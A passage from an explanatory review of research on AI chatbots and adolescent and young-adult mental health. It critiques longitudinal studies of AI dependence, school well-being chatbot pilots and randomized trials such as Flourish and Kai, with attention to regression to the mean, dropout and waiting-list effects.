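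Huang and colleagues also could not observe distress, an escape motive and dependence following one another in order, because that takes three waves of data. With only two, they had to measure both steps over the same half-year and assume that the links would be the same in the next half-year.

### Two students with identical scores

There is a more basic problem with two waves. Consider two invented students, Lin and Wei, and suppose that somebody had surveyed them four times. The study would have seen only the two middle columns:

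| | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2022 | Autumn 2022 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's depression score | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Lin's AI dependence | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Wei's depression score | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Wei's AI dependence | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The two students look the same in the 2022 data. Each was depressed but not dependent on AI in spring, and dependent by autumn. If their less depressed classmates' dependence scores stayed at 1.4 throughout, both students raise the coefficient from depression to later dependence.

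Only Wei fits the compensation account. He became depressed, and his dependence rose half a year later. Lin is always unhappy and nearly always dependent. Her dependence dropped when her phone broke in spring 2022, but it was back to its usual level by autumn. Her unhappiness and her dependence may both come from a difficult home, without either causing the other.

Researchers call Lin's case a stable difference between people and Wei's a change within a person. Telling them apart requires knowing each student's usual level, and two scores are too few to establish it. Lin's two dependence scores average 1.9, so she was 0.5 below her average in spring and 0.5 above it in autumn. With only two scores, the deviations always cancel out, so one can't be independent evidence about the other.

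With three or more waves, researchers can use a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which splits each score into the person's usual level and the deviation from it at that wave. They can then test whether an unusually bad term for a student precedes unusually high dependence in the same student. Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, used this model with four waves of Chinese undergraduates. They chose it because, they argue, standard cross-lagged studies mix differences between students with changes within each student, and so can't separate compensation from rival explanations.

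The mixing may have produced some of the 0.104, and it may have hidden a real effect of dependence on distress. The waves were also half a year apart, so both could miss distress that heavy use causes but that passes after, say, two weeks.

Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now, which has some support, at least for the technology of 2022. They also say that AI shows promise for relieving teenagers' emotional problems, but they have almost no support for this because they did not find that anyone felt better.

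### Newer studies of students

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with today's chatbots, though a repeat would be very useful. In their September 2026 review, Nagata and colleagues call longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited", and the Chinese study is their only example for mood and anxiety.

The closest recent work is on Chinese students a few years older. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, surveyed 1,451 people aged 18 to 24 between January and June 2026. Dependence in January did not directly predict anxiety in June (−0.030), but it indirectly predicted slightly less anxiety, through a tendency to avoid unpleasant feelings. However, they did not measure anxiety in January, so they can't say whether anyone's anxiety changed. Their dependence scale also covers insecurity about working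 without AI, which is quite different from emotional attachment to a chatbot.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness* reports mixed results from a three-wave study of vocational college students. Those who felt more supported by chatbots later scored higher on social anxiety (0.161), and socially anxious students later scored higher on loneliness (0.198). This would fit with chatbots displacing practice with people. But perceived support also predicted slightly lower loneliness at the next wave. Chatbots may both comfort students and make them warier of company, although the authors stress that these are predictions and not causal effects.

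### Twelve months with adults

The best evidence that AI use can come before loneliness is from adults. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. The study had 2,149 participants with an average age of 40, and 979 of them completed all four surveys, which were four months apart (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

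Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions or seeking companionship. In each wave, between 26% and 30% had done so. Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they felt and a broader set of questions about social connection.

People who felt more isolated later used chatbots more for social purposes, as compensation predicts, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated, as displacement predicts. On the broader measure, low social connection predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

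Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is closer to a person's settled view of themselves, so she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change it, while feelings of isolation change more easily. This is plausible, but the result could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn, who urge caution themselves, tested two outcomes in an exploratory analysis and found harm only on the one measured with a single question.

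Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested displacement more directly. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who chatted more intensively spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for in-person time, chatting was no longer significantly linked to well-being.

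This evidence for displacement is limited because the researchers asked about in-person time only at the second survey. They therefore measured all three links in the chain at the same time, and a confounder such as a recent move to a new city could produce the same figures. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later (−0.03), which is closer to the Chinese result. Heavy users were also less likely to return for the second survey, so the study may have lost some of the people most relevant to its question.

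### Why the teenagers and the adults differ

The studies found evidence of compensation in both China and the four Western countries, meaning that people who felt bad relied more on AI later. The findings differ on whether AI use then made things worse, and there are four obvious possible explanations for the difference.

The difference in outcome has the most direct evidence. Folk and Dunn got different results for the same people, chatbots and months when they changed only the measure of loneliness. Huang and colleagues did not measure loneliness, and a 13-year-old could easily feel more cut off from other people without scoring higher on a questionnaire about poor appetite and constant worrying.

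The type of AI probably matters as well. Folk and Dunn asked specifically about using chatbots for social purposes, whereas Huang and colleagues asked about AI in general at a time when much of it could barely hold a conversation. Products such as smart speakers are unlikely to have replaced many friends.

The effect of age is harder to judge. Teenagers see their classmates nearly every day whether they want to or not, which may protect them from the gradual isolation that an adult living alone can experience. But they are still learning how to make friends and calm themselves down, so they may have more to lose from missed practice. No study has compared teenagers and adults over time using the same questions about the same chatbots.

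Differences in method could explain the rest of the gap between the two results. Folk and Dunn used four waves, so they could separate changes over time from stable differences between people, which two waves can't do. They also waited four months between surveys rather than six. The true effect may also be small. The Chinese data are consistent with a coefficient of up to about 0.045, and Dunn expects the changes to be subtle, so the two results may not conflict.

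### What better designs found for social media

Researchers have studied social media for longer, and several teams have followed large groups of teenagers over three or more waves. Their results show that the answer can change considerably when each teenager is compared with their own usual level.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) used four annual waves of data from a US cohort of 11,876 children who were 9 or 10 at the start. When children spent more time on social media than was usual for them, they had somewhat more depressive symptoms a year later. The coefficient was 0.07 from year 1 to year 2 and 0.09 from year 2 to year 3. Depressive symptoms did not predict later social media use in any year.

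That is the opposite of what the Chinese study found for AI. Stable differences in use between children, by contrast, were not linked to depressive symptoms (−0.01), so a study that only compared heavy users with light users could have missed the effect.

Cheng and Humphrey (2026), in *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause...*, report a different result in Greater Manchester. They followed more than 25,000 pupils over three annual waves, from age 12–13 to age 14–15, and also compared each pupil with their own usual level. More time on social media or more frequent gaming did not predict a later rise in worry and low mood, for girls or boys. This held whether pupils posted and chatted or only scrolled.

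The findings there also went against the compensation hypothesis. Boys with more symptoms one year gamed less the next, perhaps because low mood makes hobbies less enjoyable.

In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020) followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents aged 13 to 19 over five waves. Depressive symptoms predicted small increases in active social media use, but use did not predict symptoms.

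Of these three careful studies, the first found that use comes before distress, the second that neither predicts the other, and the third that distress comes before use. The American children were younger, which may matter, but all the effects are small enough that differences in questions and samples could change the result. A single two-wave study of a newer technology deserves even less confidence.

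These answers can't be assumed to apply to chatbots. Most of what teenagers do on social media involves other people, so an hour there can maintain a friendship as well as displace one. An hour with a chatbot involves no other person, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, a friend who would have had that hour loses it too. This could make displacement worse. But teenagers talking to a chatbot don't see popular classmates to envy or get excluded from a group chat. If those experiences made the American children unhappier, chatbots would not cause the same harm.

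The cohorts also measured mainly time, which is a poor guide to chatbot use. Most young users in the US phone records typed for only seconds a day, so even a tenfold increase would take almost no time from other activities. But a short conversation on a bad night could matter a great deal, depending on what the teenager asked and how the chatbot replied, and a survey of daily hours would record it as almost no use.

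## Well-being chatbots in schools: pilots in Texas, New Mexico and Catalonia

Companies that sell well-being chatbots to schools try to control how the chatbot replies when a student is struggling and whether an adult finds out. Researchers have published results from two pilots of these chatbots, one in Texas and New Mexico and one in Catalonia. The American students' distress fell slightly over a month, but only 43 students supplied scores and there was no comparison group. The Catalan researchers didn't measure well-being.

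### What happens in an Alongside chat

Alongside is an app that US schools buy for students in grades 4 to 12. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, 2025) evaluated the version students used between January and June 2024. Its chatbot had more than 120 modules covering over 50 common problems, such as anxiety, low self-esteem and trouble with friends.

The chatbot begins with empathy, explains how a coping skill could help, gives practical examples and asks the student to apply the skill to their own life. After the student tries it, the chatbot asks how it went and praises the effort. The skills come from established therapies and from social skills training. Each chat is meant to be useful on its own, so a student who never comes back should still leave with something to try.

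Generative AI seems to have done little of this. The modules mixed scripted and generative content, but the only generative task the paper describes is adding validating statements such as "I understand it must be hard to feel so alone".

A separate machine-learning system screens everything students type for signs of self-harm, suicidal or violent thoughts, abuse and harassment. When it detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the student to confirm it. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how serious it is, directs the student to a crisis line and helps them write a safety plan, while the software emails and texts school staff. If the student says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours. Chats are otherwise confidential, though students can send their counsellor a summary.

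The ten-statement questionnaire that measures distress includes "I have thought about harming myself", and the software sends the school the name of any student who reports such thoughts. At one school, more than 36% of students screened positive for thoughts of self-harm, which overwhelmed the counsellors and made the school hesitant to push for follow-up questionnaires. Finding these students may have been the most useful thing the app did, but an alert only helps if somebody has time to act on it, and the evaluation did not track what happened after the alerts. Students who learned that reporting such thoughts brings a visit from a counsellor may also have answered more cautiously the next time, which would lower their distress scores even if they felt no better.

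### From 1,114 students to 43

The students were 10 to 18 years old, with an average age of about 14, and attended five public schools. At least 74% of the students at each school qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, and at least 76% were not White.

A total of 1,114 students filled in the first questionnaire and agreed to share their data. Cohen's team analyzed only those who completed at least one chat beyond the introductory session, which 301 of them did. Of these, 43 supplied usable distress scores after one month and 85 after three months. Only 26 students answered all three times, so the two columns below mostly describe different people:

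| Average score | Start → 1 month | Start → 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Overall distress | **14.33 → 12.42** (43 students) | 14.67 → 14.05 (85) |
| Depression symptoms | 1.42 → 1.20 (50) | 1.50 → 1.37 (98) |
| Anxiety symptoms | 1.39 → 1.17 (53) | 1.69 → 1.52 (102) |
| Hopelessness | 2.98 → 3.00 (51) | **3.62 → 2.99** (96) |
| Loneliness | 4.98 → 4.82 (49) | 5.19 → 4.88 (102) |
| Expected benefit of therapy | 5.46 → 5.79 (56) | 6.72 → 6.15 (103) |

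Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. Distress, the main outcome, is scored from 0 to 40, and the fall of 1.9 points after a month is 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. (The paper gives 0.34, apparently because it divides by the standard deviation of the changes rather than of the scores.) After three months the fall was only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. By then, ten students had improved and nine had got worse by more than measurement error would normally explain.

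Hopelessness is the closest of these outcomes to future orientation, since the scale for it includes statements such as "My future seems dark to me". It fell by about 0.19 standard deviations over three months (p = 0.006). This is statistically the stronger of the two results, but it is one of 12 comparisons, and hopelessness had not changed after one month.

Students used the app very little. Those who answered after a month had spent an average of about 16 minutes chatting, and those who answered after three months had spent about 18. Students who had more chats did not improve more. Cohen suggests that a single use may be enough for some students, while those who keep returning may not be getting what they need. The same pattern would also appear if the chats had no effect.

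The three-month questionnaire also coincided with state tests in Texas. Without the app, distress might have risen over those weeks, so an unchanged score could mean the app helped, but finding out would require a comparison group.

Alongside funded the research, collected the data and employed two of the six authors, who helped choose the questions and write the paper. Researchers at Northwestern University did the analysis. They had registered their plan in advance and report the disappointing results plainly. They departed from the plan in places, for example by including 10- and 11-year-olds after the sample was smaller than expected.

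### How scores can improve without any effect

Self-selection, dropout and regression to the mean could each lower the average score even if Alongside did nothing.

Students chose whether to chat after the introduction, and most did not, so self-selection could bias the results. Comparing students with their own earlier scores removes stable differences between them, but not differences in how their scores would have changed without the chatbot. A girl who decides to do something about her anxiety may open the app, but she may also talk to her mother and start going to bed earlier. Her score would then improve even if the chats did not help.

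Dropout biases the results when students who are getting worse are less likely to answer again. Suppose five students' scores fall by 4 points and another five students' scores rise by 4, where a higher score is worse, so the average doesn't change. If three of the students who got worse skip the second questionnaire, the remaining seven show an average fall of 12 / 7, or about 1.7 points, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Alongside study. Much of the actual dropout had mundane causes, such as one school collecting its devices before the last questionnaire. But a school that stops pressing for answers because so many students report thoughts of self-harm could well be losing answers from its most distressed students.

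Regression to the mean affects any group with unusually high scores at the start. A student's score reflects their usual level plus whatever made that week better or worse. A group with high scores therefore includes many students who were having an unusually bad week, and most of them will have a more ordinary one when they are next measured.

The size of the fall depends on the test-retest correlation, *r*, which measures how closely students' second scores follow their first ones when nobody intervenes. If both scores are in standard deviations from the average, then:

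$$\text{expected second score} = r \times \text{first score}$$

If students start 1 standard deviation above average distress on a scale with a test-retest correlation of 0.6, their expected second score is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. Their distress should therefore fall by 0.4 standard deviations without any help, which is more than Alongside users improved in one month.

This matters most for the evaluation's best-looking result. Cohen's team separately analyzed the 42 students whose first distress score was at or above 14.1, a clinical cut-off. Their average score fell from 20.95 to 17.71 over three months, and the paper describes their results as stronger and more lasting than those for the full sample.

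These students started 0.81 standard deviations above the average of all 85. With a correlation of 0.6, regression to the mean predicts a fall of 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points. The average for all 85 students also fell by 0.6 points, which brings the expected fall to 3.1 points, compared with an observed fall of 3.2.

The published averages also imply that the average distress score of the other 43 students, who started with low distress, rose from about 8.5 to 10.5. Regression to the mean could explain the changes in both groups, since it moves high and low scores towards the middle, whereas a program that helps distressed students has no obvious reason to upset contented ones. A real benefit for the distressed students combined with exam stress for everyone could produce the same numbers, but regression to the mean requires neither assumption.

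Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation for the one-month fall among all 43 students. Alongside recommended that teachers introduce the app to whole classes, so a bad week wasn't what led students to sign up. Self-selection, dropout, chance and a small real effect all seem more likely.

### AI4U: a randomized result and an uncontrolled one

A German trial shows how different a program can look when researchers report both kinds of result. In *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth*, Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues (2026) tested AI4U, a phone program that is neither generative nor a chatbot. It asks people several times a day how they feel and gives them a short exercise, such as one in mindfulness or self-compassion. A neural network trained on each person's earlier ratings predicts how they would feel over the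 next day after each possible exercise, and the program is more likely to offer the exercises with the best predictions.

The 49 participants were 14 to 25 years old, with an average age of 20.6, so the results apply mainly to young adults. For 30 days, each prompt was randomly assigned to have its exercise chosen either by the algorithm or by a random draw.

After the algorithm's choices, participants agreed slightly more with the statement "I can handle all the difficulties that I may encounter", a measure of momentary resilience. The gain was 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.29. The researchers detected no benefit for positive or negative feelings. With three outcomes tested and data from only 42 people, one result with a confidence interval that nearly includes zero is weak evidence.

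The uncontrolled before-and-after scores look better. Scores on a standard resilience questionnaire rose from 57.4 to 62.1. The paper reports an effect size of 0.55 for this change and 0.53 for the improvement in helpful ways of managing emotions. These effect sizes look inflated, because dividing the changes by the initial spread of scores gives only 0.29 and 0.20. Even so, a team that published only these scores could have presented AI4U as a program that builds resilience.

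The two results are compatible. Participants did exercises however the program chose them, so the randomized comparison tests only the algorithm, and the exercises themselves may still have helped. Any benefit from them would be included in the before-and-after scores, but Rauschenberg and colleagues warn that those scores could also reflect regression to the mean, the season, participants' expectations or the habit of monitoring one's mood.

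A British school trial could separate some of these explanations. According to ISRCTN's *AI-based mobile apps for supporting adolescents' mental health in schools*, the trial compares personalised AI tips from an app called MindCraft with generic advice and with self-monitoring alone, among students aged 14 to 19. If the benefit comes from monitoring one's mood, all three groups should improve. MindCraft sends its tips as phone notifications, so this trial won't test a chatbot either.

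### The Catalan pilot

*Supporting student well-being with AI agents* (Merikko and Moral Banal, 2026) describes the Catalan pilot, in which five institutions each received their own generative chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Staff decided what their chatbot could discuss, which school documents it should draw on and which adults it should refer students to. They then reviewed its answers to 48 sample questions. In spring 2025 the schools sent 363 students three or four WhatsApp messages inviting them to chat.

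Two of the five institutions, with 127 of the 363 students, were adult education centres, although the paper's title refers to secondary schools. The paper doesn't give the students' ages. The relevant figures for teenagers are those from the three ordinary schools.

Of the 286 conversations students at these schools had with the chatbot, 194 (68%) amounted to "everything is OK", a reply that some of the invitations offered. Another 15 were mostly about life plans, careers or identity. Seventeen (6%) were mainly about psychological or social well-being, and 15 of those took place at one school, whose invitation offered the reply "I need help with my health or mood". All six requests to get help from a member of staff also came from students at that school. Software assigned each conversation a single theme, so a worry raised during a chat about exams might not have been counted.

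The answer "Everything is OK" is also a poor measure of a student's well-being. It is the quickest way to answer a message from school, and a teenager who has had a bad week but doesn't want to discuss it on WhatsApp would probably choose it too.

Students quickly lost interest. At the three schools, 49% replied to the first invitation and 24% to the last, and at one school the share fell from 39% to 3%. Almost nobody wrote to the chatbot between invitations. This is very different from how some teenagers use companion chatbots, and it suggests that a well-being chatbot is unlikely to replace many friends or to be the first thing a student turns to late at night.

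The average rating conceals a large difference between the schools and the adult centres:

| Rating | Three schools | Two adult education centres |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfactory | 10 | 26 |
| Good | 22 | 6 |
| Could be improved | 19 | 1 |
| Not satisfactory | 15 | 4 |

At the schools, 48% of respondents gave one of the two highest ratings, compared with 86% at the adult centres. Most of the top ratings came from one adult centre where staff had limited the chatbot to study advice because they lacked the resources to deal with emotional matters.

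Across all five institutions, 32 of 61 students said they wanted to continue using the chatbot. This is the 52.5% given in the paper's summary, but those 32 students were only 9% of those invited. At the three schools, 23 students said they wanted to continue and 22 said they did not.

Merikko and Moral Banal did not measure students' mood, loneliness, distress, agency or resilience before or after the pilot. They also didn't check whether it reduced early school leaving, one of the problems that motivated the project. Both work for Annie Advisor, the Finnish company behind the chatbots. The pilot shows that schools can set up a generative chatbot and get some students to answer it, but it doesn't show that this helps the students.

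### Randomized trials with under-18s

Very few randomized trials of well-being chatbots have reported results for under-18s. Mohd Yaacob, Doheir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, searched six databases and found no randomized trial of a diagnostic chatbot in this age group. They mention at least one randomized trial of a different kind of chatbot, designed for body image.

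Reviews with "adolescents" in the title can also cover adults. For example, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combines trials involving "adolescents and young adults", whom it defines as typically aged 15 to 39.

The most favourable result comes from Woebot, a chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) skills. According to a poster by its maker, Woebot Health, researchers randomly assigned 141 patients aged 13 to 17 to a version of Woebot or to an online CBT skills group. The company announced in a press release, *First Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Woebot to Clinician-Led Psychotherapy*, that the chatbot was "non-inferior" for symptoms of depression, meaning that it did not do worse than the group by more than a set margin.

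That is encouraging, but everyone in the trial was seeking care for depression or anxiety, so both groups' scores would probably have improved even without treatment, through regression to the mean. The trial had no untreated group, so it can show that Woebot and the skills group did about equally well, but not how much either helped.

A second Woebot trial compared the chatbot with educational material, which makes it a better test of whether the chatbot works. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Digital Therapeutic vs Psychoeducation for Management of Mild to Moderate Depression* lists it as completed, with 246 participants aged 16 and 17. Its results do not seem to have been published, so the favourable announcement deserves some caution, because companies have less reason to publicise a disappointing trial.

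Fujita (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth*, describes a Japanese trial of emol, a chatbot with preprogrammed sessions. Of the 96 eligible young people aged 12 to 18 on psychiatric waiting lists, eight expressed interest and three consented, but all three then withdrew or were excluded, so the trial could not test the chatbot. Fujita suggests that schools might be a better setting. The Alongside figures partly support this, because signing students up was easy there but getting them to keep answering was hard.

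Two other trials have no published results yet:

- In Bangalore, students in grades 6 to 8 have a 45-minute conversation with an AI chatbot about growth mindset, the belief that abilities improve with effort. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry says that the researchers planned for about 430 students and will measure anxiety and depression. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Using Conversational AI to Teach Growth Mindset Skills to Youths in India* gives an enrolment of 383.
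- In the United States, Washington University School of Medicine is testing a chatbot from the company Wysa for preventing eating disorders. Tundra Space's *Adolescent Chatbot* lists the trial as recruiting, with 400 participants aged 13 to 17 planned.

BiotechHunter's *Chatbot Intervention to Reduce Common Digital Addictions, Sedentary Behaviors and Mental Distress* also lists the Hong Kong trial NCT06821373 as recruiting. In *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) plan to enrol 330 students aged 10 to 19 who show signs of gaming disorder or social media addiction. For five weeks, half receive educational material on WhatsApp, and the other half receive the same material plus a chatbot.

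The chatbot does not appear to be generative. Each week it asks a few yes-or-no questions to find out how ready the student is to change their habits, then sends one of several prepared packages of videos, stories and exercises for that stage of readiness. The protocol says that the chatbot will also use machine learning, but it doesn't describe a model that writes its own replies. Trained staff check for students' questions every 12 hours.

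With 165 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations if nearly everyone stayed to the end. Its main outcome is a combined score for gaming and social media addiction, with distress as a secondary outcome. Yang and colleagues will also test whether the chatbot works by making students feel more able to control their gaming and social media use, which is close to agency. None of these trials is known to have tested a chatbot that composes its own replies, so even good results would be weak evidence about the effects of the generative chatbots that teenagers already use.

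## Randomized trials with university students and other adults

Most randomized trials of generative chatbots have been with adults. In the largest trial of a well-being chatbot, distressed university students given the chatbot became less anxious and depressed than those given no treatment. A lighter app slightly improved students' mood and resilience but didn't reduce depression or anxiety. A large trial of ordinary ChatGPT use had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people better or worse off.

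### The Flourish trial

Flourish is a phone app with a generative chatbot called Sunnie. Students record how they feel, talk to Sunnie about it and get a suggested activity, such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. Badges, streaks and weekly summaries encourage them to come back.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions, one of them a community college, to the Flourish app or a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024. The researchers asked the app group to use Flourish at least two days a week. The students' average age was about 20, and nearly four in five were women.

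| Outcome (range of scale) | App group | Waiting list | Difference in change, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (0–36) | 18.93 → 19.38 | 18.48 → 17.21 | 0.26 |
| Resilience (6–30) | 18.67 → 19.31 | 19.04 → 18.73 | 0.21 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | 5.64 → 6.11 | 5.61 → 5.68 | 0.19 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 | −0.17 |

These effects are small. The last column is calculated from the published averages because the paper reports a standardized effect only for positive mood. That effect, 0.33, is larger than the calculated one because it is based only on final scores and does not adjust for the app group's slightly better starting score.

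The resilience result is notable because few chatbot studies measure resilience. However, students reported on a questionnaire whether they "bounce back quickly after hard times", so the result reflects how resilient they felt. The researchers did not observe how students coped with a setback.

Mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure of purpose and good relationships, also held up better in the app group. Several other outcomes did not differ significantly:

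- Negative mood fell by about half a point in both groups.
- Depression, anxiety and stress showed no significant effect.
- Academic self-efficacy showed none either.
- Closeness to the university improved slightly more with the app, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Cachia and colleagues plausibly suggest that the students were too healthy, and used the app too little, for their symptoms to change much. But they present Flourish as a way to prevent distress before it becomes serious, and finding no difference in symptoms over six weeks is not evidence that it does so.

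Six of the eight main outcomes were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A strict correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, which none of them reached. Chance alone would rarely produce six such results if the outcomes were independent, but they overlap, since a cheerful student is likely to give better answers on several scales. The app group probably answered more positively overall, but each result is weak evidence on its own.

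The amount of use is also uncertain because students reported it themselves. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week, but its figures for each fortnight average about 2.6.

Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, the company that developed the app, and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and holds shares in it. The other three authors, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code.

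### How a waiting list can inflate an effect

Random assignment solves some of the problems that made the school pilots hard to interpret. For example, regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. But students still know which group they are in, so the groups differ in more than their use of the app.

The researchers told the app group that they would be using a "science-based well-being app". These students may then expect to feel better, or report improvement to be polite. Students on a waiting list may be disappointed, and may put off joining a club or seeing a counsellor because they expect help later. All of these effects would widen the gap between the groups.

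Suppose an app's content raises mood by 0.1 standard deviations, users' expectations raise it by another 0.1, and waiting lowers the control group's mood by 0.05. The trial would then measure an effect of 0.25, which is two and a half times the effect of the content.

In the Flourish trial, about three-quarters of the difference in positive mood (1.27 of 1.72 points) came from a decline in the waiting-list group. Cachia and colleagues think the app protected its users from the stress of midterms and deadlines. Disappointment at being put on the waiting list could also explain the decline, and the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out effects of general engagement. A comparison group using a simple diary app would have helped test these explanations.

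*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that averages the results of many trials), covers 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants. In the 21 trials that measured it, distress fell by 0.35 standard deviations more in the chatbot groups than in the comparison groups. But chatbots had no significant advantage when the comparison group received an active alternative, such as usual treatment.

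### Three generative chatbots in 31 trials

Most of the 31 trials in the meta-analysis tested older technology. The chatbot followed fixed rules in 18 trials and picked its replies from a database in ten. Only three trials used generative systems, and even that count may be too high, because one of the models the review lists as generative is BERT, which developers normally use to interpret text rather than write it. The generative chatbots had the largest average effect on overall distress, but the estimate for depression was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

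The review's main text gives no count of trials that included under-18s. The review accepted trials in which the participants' average age was between 15 and 39, or more than half of them were in that age range. A trial of 13-year-olds would therefore not normally qualify unless its report described the participants as "adolescents and young adults".

The reviewers judged 25 of the 31 trials to be at high risk of bias, often because participants rated their own symptoms or many dropped out. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

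The pooled results also differ from those for Flourish. Across the trials, chatbots reduced depression and anxiety but had almost no effect on positive mood (0.03). Most of these chatbots taught people to manage symptoms, and many trials recruited people who had symptoms, whereas Flourish encouraged healthy students to notice and seek out good experiences. A chatbot may therefore improve one aspect of well-being but not another, depending on what it does and who uses it.

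Newer trials of generative chatbots have had mixed results. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that a chatbot from Dartmouth College reduced depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than being on a waiting list did. In the main analysis of *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial with young adults, neither an AI nor human peer counsellors reduced anxiety significantly more than no intervention did.

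### Kai, group therapy and no treatment

The largest of the newer trials, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026), studied 995 distressed university students in Israel, aged 18 to 35, with an average age of 23.1. The researchers randomly assigned 336 to an AI platform called Kai, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list, for 12 weeks.

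Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with structured exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and other approaches, checks in each morning and evening, and retains earlier conversations. Software screens for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the conversations it flags.

The table shows how much better or worse the Kai group scored than each comparison group. The first figure in each cell is for the end of the 12 weeks, and the second is for three months later. The figures come from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

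| Outcome | Kai against no treatment | Kai against group therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21, lower is better) | −2.15 → −2.08 | −2.17 → −1.65 |
| Depression (0–27, lower is better) | −1.99 → −1.79 | No significant difference |
| Well-being (0–100) | +9.16 → +10.13 | +5.72 → +6.08 |
| Life satisfaction | +2.58 → +2.79 | +1.19 → +2.17 |
| Post-traumatic stress | No significant difference | No significant difference |

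Compared with no treatment, the effect at 12 weeks was about 0.4 standard deviations for both anxiety and depression, larger than any effect in the Flourish trial. The differences lasted for three months after the program ended, but the follow-up results are less certain because about 35% of each group had dropped out by then, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

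A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison with group therapy look less impressive. It appears to describe the same trial, although it reports 977 participants. The average anxiety score fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai but rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from anxiety increasing in the other groups.

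Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than no treatment did. Students spent about as much time in therapy as others spent using Kai. They attended most of the weekly 90-minute sessions, while Kai users averaged 83 minutes a week. But each therapy group had about 20 members, which left little time for each person. Kai could also respond when a student felt anxious, and it adapted its exercises to that student.

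Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* says the trial took place during prolonged security tensions in Israel. Shoshani suggests in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that weekly meetings may not have been enough for some students under that much stress. She says she would not describe AI as "better than therapy".

Kai's advantage was surprisingly large among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety. In the Kai group, 57.9% of them dropped below the cut-off, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. Regression to the mean alone should bring down a fair share of high scores in 12 weeks. It may well have done so for post-traumatic stress, where the second paper reports that 54.3% of untreated students with high scores fell below the cut-off. Rising anxiety during the trial could explain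 why so few untreated students dropped below the anxiety cut-off, but then Kai's advantage might be smaller in calmer times.

Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the platform. As a safeguard, an assistant with no ties to the company randomly assigned the participants, and the analysts did not know which group was which.

The lonelier students spent about twice as long on Kai as the least lonely (124 minutes a week against 61), and their anxiety fell more. This is encouraging for people with little support. However, neither paper reports whether Kai made students more or less lonely, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot replaced human company.

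### A therapy app against an ordinary chatbot

Teenagers are more likely to have ChatGPT on their phones than Flourish or Kai, so it matters whether the therapeutic design makes a difference. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a small feasibility trial, which mainly tests whether a larger trial would be practical.

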